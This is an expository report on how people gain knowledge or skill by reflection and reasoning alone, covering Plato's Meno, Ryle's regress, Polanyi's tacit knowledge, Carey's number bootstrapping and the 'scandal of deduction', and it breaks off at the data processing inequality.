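# Bootstrapping competence: gaining knowledge by reflection and from first principles

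## The question and the terms it needs

Bootstrapping competence means gaining knowledge, or getting better at something, by working only with what one already has in mind. Examples include a mathematician proving a theorem without consulting anyone and a driver working out in her head how to get past an obstacle before touching the pedals. Philosophers, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such cases, mostly separately. In each case, one can ask what kind of gain the person or system made and what checked that it was real.

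### Meno's puzzle

An argument in Plato's *Meno* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924) seems to rule out gaining knowledge by reflection. After failing three times to tell Socrates what virtue is, Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing if he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

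In *The Meno*, a chapter of Larsen and Politis's *The Platonic Mind* (2025), David Ebrey finds two difficulties in Meno's own wording, one about starting an inquiry and one about finishing it. The second seems especially serious for someone who has only herself to consult. If she cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, she could reach the right one without recognizing it.

Socrates replies that he has heard from priests and poets that the soul is immortal, that it has learned everything in earlier lives, and that what people call learning is recollection. He later says that he would not insist on the details, and hardly anyone since has believed them. Readers have taken the demonstration he gives Meno much more seriously. He asks Meno to call over any one of his attendants, and Meno picks a slave boy whom nobody has taught geometry.

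Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, so its area is four square feet. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, eight square feet, would be. The boy answers that they would be twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it holds four copies of the first, which makes sixteen square feet. The right length must then be between two and four feet. The boy tries three, but that gives nine square feet. When Socrates asks again, the boy swears that he does not know. Socrates tells Meno that this is progress, since the boy has at least stopped thinking that he knows.

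Next Socrates adds three more squares to the original, making a block four feet on a side. He draws a diagonal across each small square, cutting it in half, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. McGill University's *Plato's Meno* gives this length in modern notation as √8 = 2√2, or about 2.83 feet. No fraction equals √8 exactly, so the boy could never have found the length by guessing feet and parts of feet. But Socrates had told him that he could point to the line if he preferred not to calculate its length.

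### Who found the answer?

The boy in Plato's *Meno* doesn't think of the diagonal himself. Socrates draws it and then tells him what it is called. *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato's Phaedo and Meno* (2016) quotes Russell's complaint that Socrates "has to ask leading questions which any judge would disallow". *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno* (Marshall, 2019) describes a broader charge, that Socrates hands people premade arguments bit by bit and they merely assent, though it ends up defending him as a teacher.

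Defenders concede much of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* grants that the questions are leading and that Socrates eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question. But on this reading, the boy sees for himself that the answer follows from things he already believed. Ebrey likewise stresses that the boy judges each step and takes nothing on Socrates' authority. The text partly supports this, since the boy twice commits to a wrong answer and, at the decisive step, says that he does not understand. Keith Taber, a science educator quoted in Science-Education-Research's *A topic in teaching science*, divides the credit sensibly. The boy had the knowledge and skills the proof required, and Socrates gave him a reason to think about the problem and an order in which to do it.

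So the lesson is good evidence that the boy could check a proof, but not that he could have found one. Socrates supplied the questions and the drawing, so the boy wasn't working alone. The more interesting case is the person who first thought of using the diagonal, who must have done so without a teacher to draw it.

In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) tried the dialogue on present-day adolescents and educated adults. Where the boy had gone wrong, the vast majority made the same mistake, though they could have made any number of others. Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since just before the boy says "three", Socrates has got him to agree that the length lies between two and four. Better evidence of how much the lesson teaches is that almost half of the participants, after following every question, including the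 argument about the diagonal, could not double a square of a different size. Plato had allowed for something like this, since his Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream and would become exact understanding only if someone asked him the same questions repeatedly and in varied forms.

### What the dilemma gets wrong

Meno's dilemma works only if a person either knows a thing completely or has no grasp of it at all. Gail Fine, in *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022), argues that the dilemma is valid but has a false premise, because people can inquire on the basis of true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. The boy could start inquiring because he had true beliefs about squares and halves.

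The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argues, in a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* quoted in *more Meno*, that if people could clearly state everything they know, they could neither recognise a problem nor look for its solution. Since they plainly do both, they must know important things that they cannot tell. Michael Bradie replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that the paradox can be resolved without assuming any such knowledge. Herbert Simon agreed in *Discussion: The Meno Paradox* (1977). Polanyi's premise was that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and Simon set out to describe the conditions under which this is false.

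Simple arithmetic shows how the premise can fail. Anyone can describe a number exactly, as the one that gives 1,369 when multiplied by itself, and test a candidate in a minute, without yet knowing that the number is 37. "A square of eight square feet" is the same sort of description. Bradie and Simon seem right about problems like these. But Meno had asked about virtue, and nobody in the dialogue can state a test for that. When people can recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good, they have something like the tacit knowledge Polanyi argued for, even if his general argument fails.

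### The terms

*Explicit knowledge* is what a person can state, in words or symbols, when someone asks. Most people's own telephone number is an example.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that shows in a person's performance or judgement but that the person cannot fully state. Polanyi wrote of things "that we know but cannot tell". His cycling example, in a text that *The Competitiveness of Nations* reproduces, has become standard. People can keep their balance on a bicycle without having found out how they do it. Some knowledge is tacit only for a time. Polanyi accepted that a study of the rider's movements might identify some of the muscular acts involved, though he thought such studies always leave out the knack of coordinating them.

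*Competence* is how well a person or system performs a task, whether or not they can explain how they do it. One could measure a driver's competence at parking by how often the car ends up between the lines.

*Self-reflection* is examining one's own beliefs, methods or past performance without making new observations. For example, a parent reflects when she thinks back over a month of late arrivals and realises that she always allows too little time for the school run.

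*First principles* are premises a person already accepts and uses to derive further conclusions step by step. They can be ordinary facts. For example, a shopper who knows that a tin of paint covers twelve square metres and that her wall measures thirty can derive that she needs three tins.

When she paints the wall, she will also get an *external check*, which is a way to test a conclusion without relying on the judgement that produced it. Observations, game results and the output of proof-checking programs can all serve as external checks. Counting the squares in the sand was roughly an external check on the boy's first guess, because the count did not depend on his hunch that doubling the area requires doubling the side.

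With these terms in hand, one can separate five ways in which a result may go beyond a person's present explicit knowledge:

1. Stating what was tacit. A cook who has always seasoned by feel writes down a recipe. The check is whether somebody else can make the dish from it.
2. Deriving an unnoticed consequence. The three tins of paint followed from two numbers that the shopper already had. Anyone can go through the steps again, though a wrong premise will survive that kind of checking.
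3. Judging more accurately. Someone guesses the weight of a suitcase, thinks again, and lands nearer to the figure on the scales. She may have nothing new to say about suitcases.
4. Performing better. A pianist goes over a hard passage in her head on the train and makes fewer mistakes in it that evening.
5. Learning a new fact about the world. Someone recalls that a neighbour's car has not moved for a week and that the curtains have stayed shut, and concludes that the neighbour is away. Every memory may be right and the conclusion still false, so she has to ring the doorbell to find out.

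A person can make one of these gains without the others. Many of the people Goldin and colleagues tested followed a derivation to its end but did no better on the next square.

"Bootstrapping" means different things in different fields. In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, it usually names a suspect way of reasoning. For example, a driver believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, observes that the gauge has always agreed with her beliefs, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Researchers on judgement use the word for replacing a judge with a statistical model fitted to that judge's past judgements. In the study of concepts, it means a process by which a child builds a concept that she could not have expressed in the terms she started with. Meno's puzzle arises again here. Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* quotes Carl Bereiter, who asked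 in 1985 how a child could notice a redundant step in her way of adding unless she already understood that "four" stands for a whole set as well as for the last number counted. He objected that this prior understanding is more complex than the discovery it is supposed to explain.

### How thinking can be enough for learning

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning without new input from outside the mind "learning by thinking". In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), she reviews experiments on four kinds (explaining, simulating, comparing and reasoning) and then asks how any of them is possible. The learner gains no information in the sense that information theory makes precise, but afterwards she can answer a question or do something that she could not before.

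Lombrozo starts from an ordinary inference. A driver knows that today is Wednesday and that she should not park in a certain campus lot on Wednesdays. She can know both things and still drive into the lot if she hasn't connected them. Once she draws the conclusion, she can turn the other way, allow ten minutes for the walk back to the car, and tell a colleague where to park. Her premises already implied the conclusion, but she could not act on it until she drew it.

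The same information can be easy or hard to use depending on the form in which a mind holds it. Lombrozo calls this a representation's "accessibility conditions" and explains them with numerals. A method for adding numbers written in Arabic numerals will work differently, or not at all, on Roman ones. The last digit of 48 shows at once that the number is even. The last character of a Roman numeral may not, since VII and VIII both end in I although only VIII is even. 48 can also go straight into the column multiplication taught at school. Rewriting XLVIII as 48 therefore makes new operations possible without changing the number it stands for. Lombrozo argues that thinking does the same for beliefs and memories, by producing new representations from old ones that other mental processes can then use as input.

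In reasoning, the old elements are the premises, but in explanation they are harder to identify. Some experiments suggest that people who explain things favour explanations with few "root causes", meaning causes that are themselves unexplained. For example, someone who finds the lights, the fridge and the router all dead will think of a power cut before three separate faults. On Lombrozo's account, a rule such as "explanations with fewer root causes are more probable" then works like a premise, although the person may never have put it into words and might not recognise it. A tacit rule can therefore help to produce an explicit conclusion.

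Knowledge also becomes explicit by degrees. Lombrozo draws on the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who distinguished several levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, knowledge exists only inside a procedure, such as a practised movement. At higher levels, the mind can use the procedure as data, then access it consciously, and finally report it in words. Only the last level is explicit knowledge in the sense defined above.

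None of this guarantees that a thinker will reach the truth, as Lombrozo acknowledges. Deduction from true premises must give true conclusions, and good induction usually will. She makes a weaker argument for explanation and simulation. Evolution, experience or, in machines, deliberate design has shaped these processes, so we may expect them to follow the structure of the world at least in part. This argument holds only for conditions like those that shaped the processes. Intuitive physics may work well for falling cups but badly for planets, and Lombrozo says that scientists have to learn when to trust simulations based on it. She also notes that even a false explanation can help, for instance by revealing that two beliefs conflict.

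One of her examples shows why this can matter. A child checks inside his shoe before putting it on because he has seen his family do so. When asked why, he thinks for a moment and says he is looking for spiders. This is false as a report of what moved him, since he was imitating his family. But if the people around him do check their shoes for spiders, he has worked out something true and useful from a habit he copied blindly; otherwise, he has made up a story. He cannot tell which by reflection alone, and would have to ask an adult or find a spider.

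Real minds need to learn by thinking because they cannot draw every consequence of each new fact as it arrives. A mind with unlimited memory and time could do so, and would have nothing left to discover by thinking. But the consequences of a person's beliefs are endless, an early mistake spreads to whatever she builds on it, and she does not know which conclusions she will need next year, so it makes more sense to work them out when she needs them. Lombrozo therefore expects learning by thinking in any mind, human or artificial, that has limited resources and uncertain future goals. She expects it to matter less to an artificial system that escapes those limits, or that works in so narrow a domain that it can foresee what it will need.

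Lombrozo's account doesn't explain why some of this work is so much harder than the rest. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) address this question in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, using an example from philosophy. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes that it is three o'clock, she has a good reason to, and she is right, but most people would deny that she knows it. Seeing that such a case refutes the definition takes seconds. Inventing one is moderately hard, and philosophers have failed for some two thousand years to find a definition that no such case refutes. The puzzle is why the three tasks differ in difficulty, since they would seem equally easy if philosophers had the right criterion somewhere in their minds and equally hopeless if they lacked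 it.

Baumgaertner and Molyneux argue that a plain division between tacit and explicit knowledge will not answer this, because it allows for only two levels of difficulty and there are at least three. They propose that the information is available inside the person but takes work to get at. The harder tasks contain the easier ones. Finding a counterexample means testing a number of candidate cases, and finding a definition means looking for counterexamples to a number of candidate definitions, so the work multiplies at each level. They admit that this seems at odds with experience, since recognising a counterexample feels instantaneous and inventing one feels like inspired fumbling, with no noticeable series of steps. Still, the proposal fits the boy in the *Meno* rather well. He had everything he needed to check the diagonal once he saw it, but to find it himself he would have had to try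 and reject an unknown number of other lines.

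## Philosophical arguments about skill, theory and new concepts

To follow Socrates, the slave boy needed both true beliefs about squares and the ability to draw conclusions from them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that such an ability can never consist of further beliefs, however many one adds. If he was right, someone who reflects on her own skill will not find a finished theory that she only has to write down.

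### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used "knowing that" for knowledge of facts and "knowing how" for skill. He was attacking a view he called intellectualist, on which a person acts intelligently because she first considers some proposition about what to do and then acts on it. His main objection was that on this view nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument with three premises:

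1. Whoever does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate it.

Suppose a woman makes an omelette using her knowledge of how to make one, and this knowledge consists in knowing a proposition, perhaps that the pan should be hot before the eggs go in. Suppose also that she has to contemplate the proposition to use this knowledge. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires contemplating a further proposition, and so on without end. She could therefore never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the claim that knowing how consists in knowing a proposition.

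He also thought that a person could know all the right propositions and still lack the skill. A clever chess player might teach a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent might learn to recite them all but still play badly, because he might not think of the right maxim in time or see how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply maxims would raise the same difficulty.

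Ryle borrowed a similar case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if these premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and the teacher can go on adding premises forever without helping. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out the inference. This seems right, and it limits what someone can work out from first principles alone. The shopper who needed three tins of paint started with two numbers, but she also had to be able to divide, and more numbers or rules could not have replaced that ability.

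Ryle holds that even knowing a fact takes some skill. Someone may have memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley. If she hears how far Nettlebed is from Henley but cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle would say she has only "museum-possession" of the fact she memorised. Lombrozo's driver, who knew the parking rule but didn't apply it, is in much the same position.

### The reply that skill is knowledge of facts

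Most philosophers sided with Ryle until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that skill is a kind of factual knowledge. They first examined the premise that whoever does something knows how to do it, and argued that it holds only for things people do intentionally. In their examples, Hannah digests food without knowing how to digest it, and she can win a fair lottery without knowing how to win lotteries. A driver who brakes at a red light may think that the light is red without intending to think it, so the thought needs no know-how of its own and the regress stops.

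They also denied that using knowledge requires contemplation, following Carl Ginet. Ginet had pointed out that a person leaving a room acts on her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without putting that thought into words.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that these examples don't undermine Ryle's argument. Digestion happens inside Hannah and isn't something she does. The lottery win also happened to her; she only bought a ticket, which she knew how to do. Ginet's door example showed at most that people are not conscious of contemplating propositions, and Ryle's argument did not need them to be. Noë seems right about digestion and lotteries, but there seems to be little reason to accept the reply about the door, which requires people to perform countless unconscious acts of contemplation, each of which they could have performed on purpose.

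Other critics have restated the regress argument in a form that does not depend on contemplation. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot acts intelligently, though she did not decide to remember. People can do well or badly at using the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. If doing it well always requires knowing a further fact, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that remembering the blind spot is evidence of her skill without being guided by it, much as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age. Stanley has added that if using factual knowledge always requires further know-how, using know-how might too, and Ryle's own view would then face a regress. On any of these accounts, a person must at some point act without consulting anything first.

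Stopping the regress does not show that skill *is* factual knowledge, and that has proved harder to show. According to Stanley and Williamson, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. But suppose a woman who can't swim is with an instructor, who points at someone in the pool and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She believes him, and he is right, but she still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore require her to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she must grasp the way of swimming as something to do, not just as something to watch.

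Critics suspect that this phrase reintroduces the skill under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot solve the problem. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, says that the view sounds odd only because people wrongly picture knowledge of facts as contemplative and cut off from action. He also considers a way to do without the phrase. "You could swim like that" may mean that the learner at the poolside could do so now or that she could after training, and she knows only the latter. But Glick describes a skilled swimmer, Mary, who loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim with her body as it is, but she would still drown.

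Carlotta Pavese clarifies the idea of a practical mode by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the machine can already carry out. A person who represents swimming in this way must be able to carry out each of the smallest steps, and so must be able to swim. This answers the poolside case and makes ability part of the knowledge, which is much of what Ryle wanted. *How do we know how?* (2007) presents the general worry as a dilemma about what it takes to entertain a proposition. On some readings, central cases of skill no longer count as factual knowledge, and on others almost anything does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects more bluntly that appealing to mental states which represent propositions assumes what Ryle denied.

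This dispute matters less than one might expect for a person reflecting on her own skill. Even if the swimmer knows a fact about how she swims, she may only be able to express it by saying "like this" and swimming a length, which doesn't help somebody reading her book. On Ryle's view, she can produce a theory, but the skill has to come first: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Izaak Walton drew principles from fishing, Mrs Beeton from cooking and Aristotle from reasoning, all long after people had learned to do these things well. Ryle added that giving good advice also takes the ability "to abstract, ability to express and ability to impress", and a good cook may lack these.

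Ryle thought that the resulting rules help only the half-trained. This is too strong, since experienced pilots and surgeons use checklists, and Ryle himself allowed that a generally conscientious man might remind himself of a maxim when puzzled. Explicit knowledge can also outlast the skill it describes. Stanley and Williamson say that a ski instructor who teaches jumps she cannot perform knows how to do them. Noë answers that she knows how people do them, which is different unless she used to jump herself.

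### What a cyclist cannot say

Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Polanyi was less hopeful. A cyclist, says Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, may have an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance and go on cycling. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he had worked out a rule that she obeys without knowing it. When she begins to fall to the right, she steers to the right, and the curve produces a sideways force that pushes her upright again. In modern notation, the forces balance when

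1/R = g tan θ / v²

where R is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle at which she leans, v is her speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a given lean, then, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist leaning five degrees at 18 kilometres per hour needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, she needs one of about 7 metres.

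Nobody rides a bicycle by working out this formula, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it won't teach anyone to ride. The formula is also incomplete. The balance it describes is unstable, so a rider who leans slightly too far will lean further unless she or the bicycle adjusts the curve. Researchers later removed the features that make a bicycle partly steady itself and recorded blindfolded people riding it. The riders' steering followed the rate at which the bicycle was tipping, after a short delay, and they occasionally added brief pushes to correct the lean. The researchers learned this from their instruments, and it is hard to see how the riders could have learned it by reflecting. Polanyi warned that looking inward may even do harm, as when a pianist shifts her attention from the music to her fingers and loses track of the piece.

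The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that how much of this knowledge people could ever put into words depends on why it is tacit, and he distinguishes three cases.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken because of how people deal with one another. They keep secrets, assume that others know what they know, or fail to notice that something matters. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one. For instance, certain wires had to be short, which early builders did not always realise. Such details could be written down once someone knew they mattered.

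*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of what human bodies and brains are like. Collins classifies cycling as somatic. He remarks that a bicycle would topple very slowly in the weak gravity of a small asteroid, so a rider there might have time to follow Polanyi's rule. Scientists can describe such skills and engineers can build machines that have them, even though people cannot perform the skills by following the description.

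*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of who will give way to whom, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks that nobody knows how to make this knowledge explicit. Driverless taxis now drive in traffic in several cities, which counts against the view that machines cannot acquire it. But their makers rely heavily on training with recorded driving, so the taxis' success does not mean that anyone has made the knowledge explicit.

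If Collins is right, reflection should work best on relational knowledge, though even then a person usually needs other people. The laser builder has no reason to mention the length of her wires until a colleague's laser fails. To find out how she balances a bicycle, she needs measurements, which can show that she was wrong about what she was doing.

### Success without a theory

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality, distinguishes explicit rationality, which includes knowing about probability and common errors of reasoning, from tacit rationality, which people show by making good decisions. His main example of tacit rationality is Oprah Winfrey, who was born into poverty and became a billionaire. She has partly credited her success to letting the energy of the universe lead her. Muehlhauser doesn't believe this explanation, but he infers that she must have made thousands of fairly good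 decisions and corrected her mistakes quickly. He guesses that many successful business people also have sound judgement and silly theories about it.

This evidence is flawed because it starts from the winners. Other people with equally good judgement presumably failed, and some of the winners were lucky. A long record of separate decisions and their results would be better evidence of a person's judgement than the size of her fortune. Muehlhauser's account of how such judgement develops is more convincing. In this report's terms, he argues that tacit competence grows where external checks are fast and easy. A shopkeeper learns within days whether a new display sells, so she can improve without being able to say what she has learned. Someone choosing a forty-year investment gets no such help and has to reason explicitly, which may also lead her to look for quicker feedback.

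The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, taught people who wanted to work on AI safety to avoid two mistakes about hunches. The first is to give them no weight. A mathematician can prove that a theorem is true, but she may have only a hunch about which theorems are interesting or how to look for a proof, and she will get nowhere if she ignores it. The second mistake is to build on a hunch as though somebody had already tested it.

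The example is a cyclist called Amy. Anyone can confirm that Amy can ride by watching her, but she cannot test her movements one at a time to find out which keep her upright and which are superstition. Watching her confirms that she rides well enough overall, but not that each movement helps, still less that any theory she offers about them is right. Someone with a gut feeling that the future can't be all that strange has not passed even that kind of test. The warning doesn't really contradict Muehlhauser, but it adds that people who deserve trust for what they do may not deserve it for their explanations of how they do it, or for hunches outside the area where they had feedback.

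### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

In all these cases the person already has the skill, and the difficulty is describing it. She may also lack the concepts to describe it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that she cannot get them by learning.

An experimenter might invent the word "blick" for any card that is green or square, then show a volunteer cards one at a time and tell him which ones are blicks. Fodor thought the only serious explanation of how the volunteer learns the concept is that he forms hypotheses and tests them against the cards. To succeed, he must form the hypothesis that a blick is anything green or square. But to form it he must be able to think "green or square", which means he already has the concept and has learned only that "blick" is a word for it.

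The argument generalises to every concept. A learner can combine the concepts she has, but she cannot use hypothesis testing to acquire one that she could not already express. The simplest concepts must then be innate or come from some process other than learning. In later work Fodor concluded that this applies to most concepts expressed by a single word, which few of his colleagues could accept.

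This is close to Meno's dilemma, and part of the answer is similar. *The Child as Hacker*, by Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi, treats Fodor's language of thought as something like a programming language and learning as writing programs in it. A child might build the concept of lifting out of simpler elements for causing, going and up. A programming language with a handful of instructions can express every program a computer can run, yet almost all of those programs remain unwritten. Similarly, a child born with such a language can in principle express the rules of football, but she can't actually do so until she has put the program together, and she might never find it.

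Rule and colleagues also cite work suggesting that learners add new basic elements and in effect build new languages. Fodor could correctly answer that an element defined from old ones adds nothing to what the language can express. But such an element can make the next program short enough to find. So his conclusion about expressive power may be right even if people can make very large gains in what they can actually think and do.

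### How children come to understand counting

The psychologist Susan Carey gave a more ambitious reply in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She denies that all learning consists in testing hypotheses which the learner can already state, and her main example is how children come to understand number words. Her account goes roughly as follows:

1. Infants can keep track of about three separate objects. They can also estimate larger quantities, well enough to tell eight dots from sixteen but not eight from nine. Neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven.
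2. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" and so on, much as she might recite a nursery rhyme. The words have a fixed order but do not yet stand for numbers.
3. She learns what "one" means. If an experimenter asks for one toy, she hands over one, and if he asks for any other number, she grabs a handful. Some months later she learns "two", and later still "three", by matching the toys to remembered groups of that size.
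4. At around three and a half, she notices a parallel. Going from "one" to "two" to "three" in the recited list goes with adding one object each time.
5. She extends the parallel to the rest of the list. Whatever word fits a group, the next word in the list fits the group with one more object in it. She can now find out how many toys there are by counting them.

Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The crucial part is that the child learns an ordered list of nearly meaningless words before she has the concepts they will stand for. Afterwards she can represent the exact number seven, which she could not do with either of the abilities she had in infancy.

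In *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006), Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield criticized the final step in Carey's account. At that step, the child has learned the meanings of only the first three or four number words. What she knows about them fits the ordinary numbers, but also other systems, including one that starts again at some later point, as the hours on a clock go from twelve back to one. To rule out such systems, she would already need to know that the next number is always a new one. But that is a large part of knowing what the numbers are, so Carey's account seems to presuppose what it should explain.

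Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence answered in *How to Learn the Natural Numbers* (2008) that the evidence for any inductive inference is also compatible with other conclusions. All the emeralds anyone has seen are compatible with the next one being blue, yet people learn that emeralds are green. Rips and his colleagues replied that they were asking what leads a child to this particular rule, not raising a general doubt about induction. That complaint was fair, since noticing the parallel does not settle how to continue it.

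In *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (2012), Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model that looks for a program to match number words with groups of objects, preferring short programs that fit its examples. With few examples, it learned "one", then "two", then "three". With more, it jumped to a general rule: if there is one object, say "one"; otherwise set one object aside, find the word for the rest, and say the next word in the list. The model could also express clock-like counting systems, but those take longer programs, and ordinary counting didn't justify the extra length.

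So a preference for simplicity can take the place of the prior concept of number that Rips and colleagues thought was necessary. But the model could already step through a word list and apply a procedure to its own results, so critics can fairly say that it had the parts of the general rule from the start. This makes the model a good answer to Rips but a poor one to Fodor, because it shows how a learner could find the number concepts without showing that they go beyond what she could already express.

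A study of children raises a further objection. In *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?* (2012), Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested children who could already count out the right number of toys on request. An experimenter told the child how many objects were in a box, added one more, and asked which of two numbers was in the box now. Many did not reliably choose the next number, even when the numbers were fairly small. They seem to have learned counting as a procedure first and understood the rule behind it only later, which is not the order Carey's last step suggests.

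### Reflection as a higher level of knowing

Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024), in *Beyond the mirror*, offer a general account of how understanding could follow practice in this way. They reject Carey's theory, along with several others, because it starts from innate representations that stand for things in the world, like signals in a code. A code has meaning only for someone who already knows what it stands for. Tree rings, for example, show a tree's age only to someone who knows that trees add a ring each year. Recoding does not help either, because it keeps the same meaning in a new form, as when a telegraph operator sends the letter S as three dots.

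Allen and colleagues argue in their own account, interactivism, that to represent something is to anticipate what one could do with it. Someone reaching for a cup anticipates picking it up. Her anticipation presupposes that the cup isn't broken, and will fail if it is, even though she hasn't thought about breakage. A two-year-old likewise acts in many ways as if hidden objects continue to exist, such as by looking for a toy under a cloth. Allen and colleagues deny that she believes that they do, because she can handle the toy but not its permanence, and so has nothing to anticipate about permanence itself.

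Reflection begins when a second system in the brain can interact with the first, much as the first interacts with the world. Allen and colleagues think this becomes possible at about age three and a half to four, as the brain matures. The child can then explicitly represent what her habits had presupposed. Her new knowledge has its own presuppositions, which she can represent only through a further level of reflection. For example, a small boy may prefer toy cars without any idea of himself as someone who prefers them. Later he can form that idea, and later still he can compare the kind of person he thinks he is with other kinds he might become.

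Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard devised a test for the first of these transitions. An experimenter holds a block at a 45-degree angle and asks whether it will fall or stay up when released. She repeats the question with a second block, then with the two blocks leaning against each other. Three-year-olds get the last question wrong, while four- and five-year-olds nearly always get it right. Allen and colleagues take this to mean that the older children can represent the relation of mutual support, which, unlike a block, cannot be picked up or pushed. A follow-up study added another task meant to require reflection, and measures of self-control, working memory and mental flexibility. The results favoured reflection over those abilities as the explanation.

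The experiments are good evidence that something more than self-control changes at about four. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because older children have also had an extra year of playing with blocks and hearing people talk about what holds things up. Allen and colleagues complain that recoding old content produces nothing new, yet in their own account the child's habits already contain that content before she reflects. They could reply that the knowledge is new because she could not previously use it in a new situation, as the leaning blocks require. But Lombrozo says much the same about turning XLVIII into 48. Both accounts describe a real gain. In this case, the child becomes able to state what she knew only tacitly and then use it to make predictions.

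The results of reflection also need to be checked against outside evidence. If reflection reveals the assumptions behind a person's habits, it will reveal false ones as readily as true ones. A man who has always reached for the light switch on the left of the door may realise that he expects every switch to be on the left. He has then learned what he expects, but he still doesn't know where the switch is in the next room.

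Allen and colleagues end their account of the levels with Aristotle, an example Ryle had also used. Aristotle began by abbreviating the names in his examples of arguments. The abbreviations became variables, so that "all A are B" could stand for any sentence of that form. He could then examine the forms and work out a system of valid ones. Ryle would stress that people had reasoned well without the formula long before this. But nobody could have asked which forms of argument are valid without some way of representing a form, and Aristotle could represent forms in writing and keep them in front of him.

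## Formal results on whether deduction adds information

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This makes deduction safe, but also makes it hard to say what anyone gains by it.

Suppose Anna picks two different primes below 100 at random and tells Ben only that their product is 8,633. Ben tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. After 23 failures, he finds that 89 goes into it exactly 97 times. Using only the number and the rules of arithmetic, he seems to have learned which primes Anna picked. But according to some standard results about information, he had all of that information before he started dividing.

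### The case against any gain

In the early 1950s the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed to measure the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, give two versions of the measure:

CONT(A) = 1 − Pr(A)

INF(A) = −log₂ Pr(A)

Here A is a statement and Pr(A) is its probability before any evidence. CONT is the share of the possibilities that A excludes. INF is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

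There are 25 primes below 100, which form 300 pairs. "The product is 8,633" is true of only one pair, so its probability is 1/300 and it carries about 8.2 bits. "The primes are 89 and 97" excludes the same 299 pairs, so it adds no information. The equation 8,633 = 89 × 97 is true whichever primes Anna picked, so its probability is 1 and it carries no information.

*A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (De Araújo, 2014) sets out the general argument that deduction adds no information. If some premises imply a conclusion, then "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a tautology, a statement that logic alone makes true. Tautologies rule out no possibilities, so they carry no information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked what the point of logic and mathematics would then be. Carl Hempel had accepted the conclusion and said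 that a theorem could be new only psychologically, because people had not noticed that their axioms committed them to it. That seems true of Ben, but it gives no way to measure how much he gained.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication leads to a similar result. Let W be what someone wants to know about, X the data she has, and Y anything she computes from X without looking at W again. The data processing inequality is

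I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

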